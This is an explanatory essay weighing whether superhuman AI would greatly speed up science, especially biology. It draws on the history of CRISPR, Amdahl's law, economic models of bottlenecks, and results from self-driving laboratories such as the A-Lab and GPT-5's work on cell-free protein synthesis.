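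The history is less favourable to him than that, because in the 1980s nobody knew that CRISPR was an immune system.

| Year | What researchers did | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA | DNA sequencing |
| 2005 | Three groups matched the DNA between the repeats to viruses | Databases of DNA from many species |
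| 2007 | Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues showed that the sequences protect bacteria | Bacteria and viruses grown together |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a missing part of the cutting system | Sequencing of the bacterium's RNA |
| 2012 | Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues made the protein cut DNA of their choice | Purified protein and RNA |
| 2013 | Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups edited genes in human cells | Human cells grown in the laboratory |

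Nobody published evidence of what the repeats were for until 18 years into Amodei's 25. A genius could hardly have worked it out in 1987 by comparing the repeats with the DNA of many viruses and bacteria, because biologists had sequenced so little of that DNA. The first complete genome of a bacterium wasn't published until 1995.

People also thought of using CRISPR quickly. In 2008, a year after the experiments on immunity, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system targets DNA and pointed out that this could be useful outside bacteria. Biologists had been building other proteins to cut chosen genes since the 1990s, so they already knew how useful such a tool would be. Researchers spent the next four years mainly finding out which parts the system needed and how they fit together.

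A weaker version of Amodei's claim still holds. The 2005 discovery came from comparing sequences on a computer. One of the three groups, led by Francisco Mojica, had made the connection in 2003, but several journals rejected the paper, delaying publication by more than a year. Many of the later experiments used bacteria or test tubes and took days or weeks each. A team that had recognised the importance of CRISPR at once and chosen every experiment well could probably have edited human genes several years before 2013. That would still be a big gain, but Amodei's version suggests a gain of decades.

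### Do a few tools drive biology?

Amodei thinks biology advances mainly through a few discoveries like CRISPR. His other examples include microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and a way to make neurons fire by shining light on them. He estimates that scientists make perhaps one such discovery a year and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He believes they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

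Amodei does not say how he arrived at these numbers, and a percentage of progress seems hard to measure. Krauss's 149 prize-winning methods and tools average about 1.2 for each year of Nobel Prizes across all of science, so Amodei's rate of one a year in biology alone must use a looser standard. But the general idea has respectable support from the biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Amodei quotes. Brenner thought that progress depends first on new techniques, then on new discoveries, and last on new ideas.

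How much a tenfold increase would achieve depends on the other half. Suppose that these discoveries account for exactly half of progress, that they come ten times as fast, and that everything else continues as before. If the two halves simply add up, biology advances

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast.

Suppose instead that every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, and that each takes half the time. Speeding up one kind tenfold then cuts the total time to 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, so biology advances only about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei expects a larger speedup than either calculation gives, because he thinks most other work in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries and would speed up with them.

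Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that talent limits these discoveries. One is that a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Krauss looked at the inventors of the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the centrifuge and PCR, a method for copying DNA. Most were little known and had never made a major discovery before, and three did the work for their doctoral theses. This is evidence against Amodei's point, although ten tools is a small sample and unknown researchers greatly outnumber famous ones.

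Krauss's evidence fits another of Amodei's reasons much better, that successful projects are often small and cheap. Six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, and the first versions of the others cost less than $10,000. The physicist Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator for the equivalent of $467. Lack of money evidently did not delay these tools, though it can delay their later use, since the collider that found the Higgs boson cost billions.

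PCR is probably a better example for Amodei than CRISPR. Kary Mullis needed little more than a test tube, a few chemicals and some heat to develop it in the 1980s, and a group that included Kjell Kleppe had described much the same idea in 1971. However, PCR also requires short pieces of DNA made to order, which took chemists a great deal of work to produce in 1971, so few laboratories could have used the method if it had been developed then.

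Cheap tools can also depend on years of earlier experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* discusses Amodei's claim and argues that faster experiments would help researchers build AI models of cells, which would make new tools much easier to invent. In that case, more intelligence and faster experiments would each make the other more valuable. Evans, who reviewed Krauss's book for *Nature*, also thinks AI systems will be most useful for designing scientific tools.

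### Discoveries made twice and discoveries overlooked

Individual cases can support either side, so it would help to know how long it usually takes to make a discovery once it becomes possible. One clue is how often people make the same discovery independently. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In 1988, a French and a German scientist each discovered giant magnetoresistance, a large change in electrical resistance caused by a magnetic field, which later greatly improved hard drives (KUNC, *The Year of the Higgs and Other Tiny Advances in Science*, 2013). Both used metal layers a few atoms thick, which physicists had only recently learned to make well.

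Frequent duplicates would mean short waits. Suppose that news of a discovery takes a year to spread, and that other researchers would make it by themselves at an average rate of r times a year. The chance that at least one of them does so before the news arrives is

1 − e⁻ʳ.

If half of all discoveries had a duplicate, r would be about 0.69, and other researchers would have needed only about a year and a half on average to make the same discovery. A much faster thinker with the same tools and knowledge would then have saved little time on any one discovery. But nobody knows the true share, because lists like Ogburn and Thomas's leave out discoveries that only one person made. Duplicates also don't always result from a new instrument. Several people independently developed the theory behind the Higgs boson in 1964, working from the same recent ideas.

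Other discoveries went unrecognized for decades although there was no physical obstacle. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when three of them reported similar results. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) describes papers that attracted little attention at first and became highly cited many years later. It also discusses "undiscovered public knowledge", the information scientist Don Swanson's term for knowledge that is in print but that hardly anyone knows about. An AI system that can read the whole scientific literature should be good at finding it.

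In 1986, Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which turns people's fingers cold and white, without running any experiment. He had read in separate papers that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and that blood flows poorly in people with Raynaud's, and almost nobody had connected the two. Doctors still had to try the treatment on patients. In 1989, a small trial found that it helped people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those who had it because of another disease.

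## If experiments take time, how fast can discovery go?

Don Swanson got his idea about fish oil from reading alone, but doctors still needed a trial to test it. An AI system that reads thousands of times faster than a person could make such a suggestion in an afternoon, but the trial would take just as long. Few people deny that such waits exist, but they disagree about how much the waits slow science as a whole. Forecasts of what follows superhuman AI range from no sudden discoveries in the first year to a century of progress in biology within ten years.

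### Kelly's case against thinkism

In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He says "not much" would happen the next day. Believers in a sudden leap expect such a machine to take over the internet's spare computing power, work out within hours how artificial proteins fold, and email orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, they expect a courier to deliver proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better devices.

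He thinks the believers confuse intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything biologists have published, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. No one can speed up a cell's metabolism, and even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. In his view, computer models do not remove the wait, because someone has to check them against the real system, which runs at its own pace.

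*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a later essay from Kevin Kelly's The Technium, adds that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. That is probably true, but it matters less than Kelly suggests, because a simplified model can still predict accurately. A model of the solar system, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the planets and still predicts eclipses centuries ahead.

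Kelly argues convincingly against an overnight transformation. Two days allow for one round of testing at most, and a new kind of device would almost certainly fail several times before it worked. But he also expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and he doesn't estimate by how much, saying only that experiments on living things take days, months or years. A hundred experiments run one after another would take ten months at three days each and two centuries at two years each.

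*Think Twice*, a blog post from 2013, argues that researchers can speed up discovery by running experiments faster, getting more out of each one, running more of them at once and choosing better ones. For example, instead of dropping weights from a tower, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, and repeat this thousands of times in the time it takes to carry the weights up the tower. *Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, which produced jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It guesses that innovation was three or four times as fast during the war as before it.

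That figure is only a guess, and some wartime inventions were older than the war, such as the jet aircraft, which first flew a few days before it began. Still, chemical reactions took as long in 1943 as in 1933, so any gain in speed came from money, people and urgency. The Manhattan Project simultaneously developed several ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work. An AI system could plan a project like that, but it would need factories and tens of thousands of workers to carry it out.

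### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei accepts most of Kelly's obstacles and still expects very rapid progress. He thinks people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. A laboratory with no mice left gains little from more ideas, just as an air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful, and expects some of these shortages to ease over time.

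| What limits intelligence | Example | What might ease the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests in a dish that replace tests on animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few measurements | A bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Each part of human metabolism affects many others | Tools such as CRISPR that change one part precisely |
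| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for drug trials | Better rules, or drugs that need less testing |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Dario Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people what to do. He expects biologists to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and expects it to eliminate most cancer and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

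Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Although both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold, the two views are consistent if every discovery involves a fixed delay and many discoveries can proceed at once. Suppose each discovery takes five year-long rounds of experiments and none depends on another. A thousand discoveries would then take five years, the same as a hundred, and none would arrive in the first year.

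The weak point is Amodei's assumption that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. The history of gene editing contains a long chain of dependent discoveries. Biologists found the structure of DNA in 1953, learned to sequence it efficiently in 1977, completed the first genome of a bacterium in 1995, matched the DNA between the CRISPR repeats to viruses in 2005 and edited human genes in 2013. For five steps like these to fit into ten years, each would have to take two years on average, including the time to build any new instruments. That seems possible with excellent planning, but a chain of 20 such steps would not fit.

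Amodei admits that even if his prediction of 150-year lifespans came true, nobody could confirm it within ten years. He suggests that the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would show within months whether a treatment works. Researchers would first have to check that the marker predicts how long people live, which could take decades unless they can use blood samples from old studies whose participants have since died.

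### Does Amodei underrate superintelligence?

Some readers think Amodei's forecast is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people for the whole 5 to 10 years, and sees no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit the speed of progress.

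Other critics reply that people differ greatly in ability although every human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would be surprising if the benefits of intelligence stopped just above the level of the most able people. This is a good reason to expect much greater intelligence but a weaker one to expect much faster progress in biology, because Amodei can agree that an AI might become far smarter and still have to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

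But he also says that intelligence will find ways around the obstacles over time, for instance by replacing an animal study with a test in a dish. If so, a system far more intelligent than the Nobel winners should find more of them, and sooner. A forecast that keeps intelligence roughly constant for ten years would miss that gain. The size of the gain depends on how many slow experiments have a faster substitute.

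### Ways around a slow experiment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks many experiments do take time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, it grants that even a civilisation of very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait. It compares them to a shopper whose trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

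The institute then argues that a good thinker can shorten the hour in the shop too. Sometimes old data already contain the answer, as they largely did for general relativity. Sometimes a quicker test is just as reliable, or one complicated experiment can answer several questions. When only quick, unreliable tests are available, a researcher can run many of them side by side. If each gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of 15 tests is right about 95% of the time.

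That figure holds only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose a drug becomes poisonous only after the liver breaks it down, and all 15 tests use skin cells in a dish. Every test will wrongly pass the drug, and so will any further tests on skin cells. A better thinker might add a test on liver cells, but only after realising that the liver matters.

Better apparatus can also save time. An AI system might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately from a laboratory. The institute also suggests a bacterium controlled by radio signals, so that the AI would not have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Developing these tools would take experiments too. If a new method takes two years to develop and cuts each test from six months to one, it saves time only in a project with at least five tests that must be run one after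 another. With ten such tests, the project would take 34 months instead of 60.

Finally, the AI could skip the test and design for several possible outcomes, as engineers did when they gave navigation satellites two clocks. It would take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true. This approach fails if none of the guesses is true.

The institute compares software with space probes as evidence that thought can replace tests. Programmers try things constantly because they can easily fix a failed attempt. Nobody can repair a probe near Jupiter, so engineers plan it carefully and give it general-purpose instruments that they can use for new experiments later. People do think more when they can't easily try again. But engineers also shake probes, freeze them and test them in vacuum chambers before launch, and they rely on physics that others tested long ago.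 Their success shows how well careful planning works after the parts have been tested.

### What the Human Genome Project shows

The institute's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The institute says researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment.

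The Human Genome Project began in 1990, but researchers did most of the sequencing in the 15 months or so before they announced a draft in June 2000. In that time, the share of the genome they had sequenced rose from about a tenth to about nine tenths. They spent most of the last three years, up to 2003, closing gaps and correcting errors.

A rise like that still supports the institute's general point. Faster sequencing machines had arrived, and a private company, Celera, was racing to finish first. But the early years had gone mainly into mapping the chromosomes and developing cheaper methods, as planned, so the late rise overstates how much the whole project sped up. The project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, so it went about 15% faster.

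Sequencing is also unusually easy to divide. Laboratories cut the DNA into pieces and read them at the same time, because reading one piece doesn't depend on having read another. An experiment that follows three generations of mice can't be divided this way, because each generation has to mature and breed before the next is born.

The finished genome also lacked about 8% of the DNA, mostly long repetitive stretches. The machines of the time read DNA in short fragments, and those from repetitive stretches looked so alike that nobody could tell how they fitted together. Researchers published the missing parts only in 2022, after machines were developed that could read much longer fragments. The project is therefore a good example of clever people widening a bottleneck, although the last 8% had to wait 19 years for a new tool.

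### What faster thinking saves

The shopping trip follows a rule that computer designers call Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes S times as fast, the project as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

times as fast. However large S gets, the result stays below 1 / (1 − f).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of experiments run one after another. An AI system might think a thousand times as fast, choose experiments well enough to make two thirds of them unnecessary, or do both.

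| | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1.5 days | 6 years | just over 6 years |
| Two thirds of experiments removed | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Both | 1.5 days | 2 years | just over 2 years |

Faster thinking and better choices each save about four years, and together they save almost eight. After that, even infinitely fast thinking would save only another day and a half, while removing one more six-month experiment would cut the remaining time by a quarter.

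The answer depends heavily on f, the share of the work that AI can speed up, and estimates differ widely. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 90% of what slows down pure mathematics but only 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, mathematics could then go up to 10 times as fast, and aviation up to about 1.4 times. Yudkowsky guessed that thinking a thousand times faster would speed up AI research 50-fold, which would follow if thinking took about 98% of the research time.

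The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, uses the same law against Amodei's forecast. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes to steps such as getting a grant, which takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, breeding mice with the right genes, which takes many months, and approvals, contracts and peer review. Blekhman thinks AI currently improves almost none of these steps.

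But 5% understates how much a very capable AI could speed up, because it leaves out designing experiments and analysing the results. Several of the delays Blekhman describes are also waits for other people to think. A paper can sit for months before a reviewer spends a day on it. Universities and funders may be slow to change such habits, as Blekhman expects, but they could decide to remove these delays, whereas they can't decide to make a mouse grow faster.

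In Amdahl's law, the list of tasks is also fixed. Duraisamy notes that the share of time each task takes could change once AI passes some threshold, for example if it creates tools that shorten the physical work. The law gives a fair estimate for a laboratory that replaces its thinkers with AI and changes nothing else, but over a decade or two people would probably make many other changes.

### What better choices save

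In the ten-year project, better choices helped as much as a thousandfold gain in speed, but they too have a limit. Suppose a biologist's project needs 12 successful tests, each building on the last. Each test takes a month, and one in 20 of the possible tests would succeed. Someone who picks blindly needs 20 tests on average for each success, so the project takes 240 months, or 20 years. Someone who always picks correctly still needs 12 months.

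Perfect choice therefore brings a 20-fold gain, which is the maximum because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. The gain over real biologists would be smaller, since they do not pick blindly. If one in five of their tests succeeded, they would finish in five years, and perfect choice would make them five times as fast.

Discovery cannot take less than the remaining year. In a simulation by Luuk, even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 units when each took one.

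Extra laboratory capacity can sometimes substitute for intelligence. If exactly one of 20 candidates works at each stage and a laboratory can test all 20 together, a researcher with no judgement also finishes in 12 months. The perfect chooser runs 228 fewer tests, which may save a great deal of money but saves no time. Intelligence therefore saves the most time when tests are too expensive to run in bulk, or when there are far too many candidates to try.

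Finishing in less than a year requires changing the model's assumptions, with either a shorter test or a route that has fewer stages. If each test took a week, the same 12 stages would take 12 weeks. A superintelligence might well find such a test, but being good at choosing among existing tests doesn't guarantee that a shorter one exists.

### Can thinking stand in for experiments?

Both calculations leave some experiments that thinking cannot replace. Economists use a formula that makes this assumption adjustable. Let I be the amount of intelligence, E the amount of experimental work and Y the rate of discovery, with all three equal to 1 today. Then

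Y = (0.5Iʳ + 0.5Eʳ)^(1/r),

where r measures how easily intelligence and experiments can replace each other. When r is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half experiments. Unlimited intelligence then only doubles the rate of discovery. The table keeps experiments at 1 and raises intelligence alone.

| r | Discovery with I = 100 | With I = 1,000,000 | With unlimited I |
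|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| Very close to 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 0.5 | 30 | about 250,000 | no cap |

When r is below zero, experiments cap the rate of discovery. But at −0.1 the cap is 1,024 times today's rate, so proving that a cap exists does not show that it is low. When r is above zero, there is no cap, and discovery continues even if E falls to zero. That is plausible in pure mathematics but hard to believe in drug development, because drugs eventually have to be tested in people.

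The value of r probably differs between fields and may change over time, and E can change too. With r at −1, ten times as much experimental work would raise the cap from 2 to 20, so building laboratories might be the most useful thing an abundant intelligence could do.

Economists have made similar assumptions about research, sometimes without noticing how much depends on them. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into finding questions, having ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. They warn that any stage can become a bottleneck. But their model multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so making idea generation ten times as productive makes science ten times as productive, even if testing never improves. This matches the third row of the table and is much more favourable to AI than Amdahl's law.

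The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, starts from Amodei's phrase about marginal returns and builds a stricter model. In the model, machines do some of a laboratory's many tasks, r is below zero, and the laboratory can move its budget between tasks. Suppose that r is −1 and that AI does half the tasks for almost nothing. The laboratory can then spend the money it saves on the other half, so experimental work doubles and discovery rises fourfold instead of twofold.

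With nearly complete automation the gains become enormous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the most research that L human researchers could produce with unlimited computing when AI does a share α of the tasks:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − r). When r is −1, σ is 0.5, and automating half the tasks allows four times as much research, automating 90% allows 100 times as much, and automating 99% allows 10,000 times as much. The gains are so large because all the researchers move to the few tasks that are left.

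Unlike people, time cannot be moved from one task to another. A laboratory that doubles its spending on mice gets twice as many mice, but they age no faster. So these formulas fit experiments that researchers can run in parallel much better than a long series of experiments that must run one after another.

### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole US economy. They call the tasks "weak links" because the task a society does worst holds back everything else, just as a chain can carry only as much as its weakest link can. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3, which means tasks are very poor substitutes for each other.

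At that value, an AI that did all cognitive tasks, which together now make up a third of the economy, with infinite productivity would raise total output by just under a fifth. With σ at 0.5, it would raise output by half. Infinite productivity in only the tasks that software does now would raise output by 2% or less.

Part of their evidence is the history of computers. Chips have improved enormously, yet the share of US business income that pays for computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have used so much more of it that its share would have risen. Charles Jones (2026) also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives a person 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

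An AI that could decide what to calculate would remove that weak link, so the history of computers is an imperfect guide. Jones and Tonetti find that growth comes mostly from giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while the existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at their past pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so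 the model no longer applies at that point, but growth would be extremely fast before then. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors would aim at the worst bottleneck because fixing it would make the most money. This is close to the institute's argument that fast thinkers would work on whatever was slowing them down. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, expects automation to come sooner and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

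In other models, the outcome depends heavily on whether machines can eventually do the tasks that hold back growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), by contrast, people keep their place in the economy even with unlimited computing if at least one essential physical task can never be automated.

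None of these models measures the trade-off between thinking and experiments. The value of 0.3 comes from estimates of how firms combine machines and workers. Replacing mouse studies with better reasoning is a different kind of substitution, so 0.3 should not be applied to biology.

### What the two sides could measure

To make progress on the disagreement, researchers would have to start by measuring how much waiting delays projects in each field. They would have to record which step held up the next, and whether the delay came from a biological process, a machine or a committee. Adding up all the hours of waiting would overstate the delay, because two experiments that run side by side delay a project only as much as the longer one. These records would replace guesses about how research time is divided, such as 5% for hypotheses in biology or 90% for thinking in mathematics.

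Researchers could also test how many experiments good judgement saves. Before a round of tests, an AI system and a group of experts would each rank the candidates. A reader of Blekhman's essay proposes that laboratories then test a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones. If the low-ranked candidates succeed just as often, the ranking is worthless. If the AI's top choices succeed four times as often as the experts', the AI would need about a quarter as many tests to find the same number of successes.

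Research budgets might help estimate r. In Benjamin Jones's model, making research machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times their share of the budget, so a laboratory that spends 30% of its budget on machines speeds up by 0.3%. When bottlenecks are strong, that share shrinks as the machines improve. With half the tasks automated and r at −1, it falls from 50% to 9% once machines become 100 times as cost-effective as people. If thinking could easily replace experiments, the share would grow instead. An estimate based on budgets would have to separate AI from microscopes and other equipment, and allow for the new tasks that machines take over.

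A more direct test would give some laboratories much better AI than others while keeping their equipment, staff and animals the same. Kelly would expect the extra discoveries to level off quickly, and the institute would expect them to keep coming as the AI improved. Amodei would probably expect them to level off at first and then pick up, as the AI found quicker ways to answer the same questions. To see whether the AI was doing this, the laboratories would have to record each year how long each kind of question takes to answer.

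## What changes when machines run the experiments?

Much of the waiting in a laboratory is for people to prepare samples, find time on an instrument, read the results and decide what to try next, rather than for the physical process being studied. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to help choose the next one. Researchers already use these laboratories to work on chemicals, materials and proteins, so there is some evidence of how much time they save.

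### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

Suppose chemists want the highest possible yield of a dye. They decide which ingredients and temperatures the machines may use, and the software proposes a few hundred recipes within those limits. For each recipe, a statistical model predicts the yield, μ, and estimates the prediction's uncertainty, σ.

The software then has to choose which recipe to test. Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which gives each recipe a score such as

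score = μ + κσ,

where κ sets how strongly the software favours the unknown. If one recipe has a predicted yield of 70%, give or take 2 points, and another has 62%, give or take 10, then with κ at 2 the scores are 74 and 82. The software picks the second recipe, which looks worse but could turn out to be much better.

Next, the software turns the recipe into instructions for particular machines, and robots measure out the ingredients and heat them. An instrument measures the dye. If the yield is 75%, the model raises its predictions for similar recipes and reduces their uncertainty. Then the cycle starts again.

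*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes this kind of search from the work of an "AI scientist", which would form, test and revise hypotheses. On King's scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, a system that runs experiments by itself on a question people have defined is at level 3. At level 5, it would also decide which problems matter and invent new methods.

### From Adam to the A-Lab

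Ross King led the work on Adam, a robot he describes as the first machine to discover something new by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. Adam studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes code for the enzymes involved. Adam stored what they did know as logical statements, worked out which genes might be responsible, grew yeast strains to test these hypotheses, and adjusted the probability of each one. Its first discoveries were reported in 2009. Adam could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day, but each one took days because automation did not make the yeast grow faster.

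King's next machine, Eve, screened possible drugs and used early results to choose which compounds to test next. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes machines that others built on this idea, including a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved freely around an ordinary laboratory. In 2020 the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as good at using light to make hydrogen from water as the ones it started with.

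The best-known self-driving laboratory is probably the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and bake powders to make new materials. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data with colleagues and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab's software had matched the X-ray patterns to predicted crystals in which each metal has its own fixed position. In many cases, a known material with the metals mixed at random would have fit the pattern equally well. *Nature* later corrected the paper (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

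The critics doubted the analysis, not the robots' ability to mix and bake. A mistake in analysis can do more damage in a self-driving laboratory than in an ordinary one, because the software uses each result to choose the next experiment. If the software wrongly records a success, the laboratory may spend days making more of the same material.

### GPT-5 and the cheaper protein

The most thoroughly documented recent result in biology concerns cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without living cells. It uses a mixture of DNA, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and had the model look for a cheaper mixture.

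GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 mixtures. Robots filled the plates, kept them warm (usually for 20 hours), and measured how much of a glowing green protein each mixture had made. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

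Olsen, Copeland and colleagues had set the previous record with help from statistical software. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2026) reports that they needed 1,231 mixtures and about 175 hours of laboratory work. GPT-5 beat this strong human result but used 24 times as many tests.

GPT-5 also accounts for only part of the 40%. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the old mixture, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both. The total cost fell from $1,676 to about $1,283 per litre, a saving of $393. The other ingredients in the old mixture together cost only $143 per litre, so at least $250 of the saving came from lysate and DNA, whose amounts GPT-5 did not choose. GPT-5 did find mixtures that made more protein despite containing less of the two most expensive ingredients.

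Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round, after the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues, and Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the lysate. Smith and colleagues did not test ordinary optimisation software on the same robots, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning and how much from testing so many mixtures. There is some evidence that the reasoning helped, because GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients that had mattered most to Olsen's team, including ribose, before it had seen their paper.

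Ginkgo's staff still wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and changed stock solutions that formed solid particles or were hard to dispense accurately. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 proposed, though most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) warns that the result covers one protein in one system. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine.

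### Results in materials and chemistry

In materials science, software now proposes candidate materials much faster than anyone can make them. Zhao (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports on ElementsClaw, an AI system from Alibaba and two Chinese universities that looks for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. It screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics-chip time and picked out 68,000 candidates. The main public database has collected about 2,000 superconductors over several decades. The researchers made four of the candidates, and all four were superconductors.

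All four attempts succeeded, which is encouraging, but the team presumably chose candidates that looked promising and easy to make. None of the four is obviously useful. The best works only below 6.5 kelvin, while the alloy in most hospital scanners works up to about 9. At the A-Lab's 2023 pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 55 years to try all 68,000 candidates.

Many predicted materials may also be impossible to make by any known method. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the chip-materials company Discovered Materials, tested seven AI models on finding new materials that conduct heat but not electricity. The best model found an average of four per run, judged by calculation alone. Only one material from all seven models had a plausible way to be made.

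The A-Lab has become much faster, and Sisson reports that it now works day and night at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a powder spills, the robots often can't recover on their own, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, sometimes from bed. Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), from a University of Toronto group with 50 self-driving laboratories, also gives a figure of 100 times, for a spin-off company that looks for fluids to cool data centres. These figures are hard to interpret because a laboratory that handles 100 times as many samples a day does not necessarily find a useful material 100 times sooner.

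*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), a smaller study from Toronto, describes an AI agent that helped find the best oxidant for making a dye. In a replay of stored data, the agent chose which of 28 samples to measure and reached the best one at about the seventh measurement, half the 14.5 that a random order would have taken on average. The chemical reactions had already finished, so the agent saved instrument time but did not shorten the reactions.

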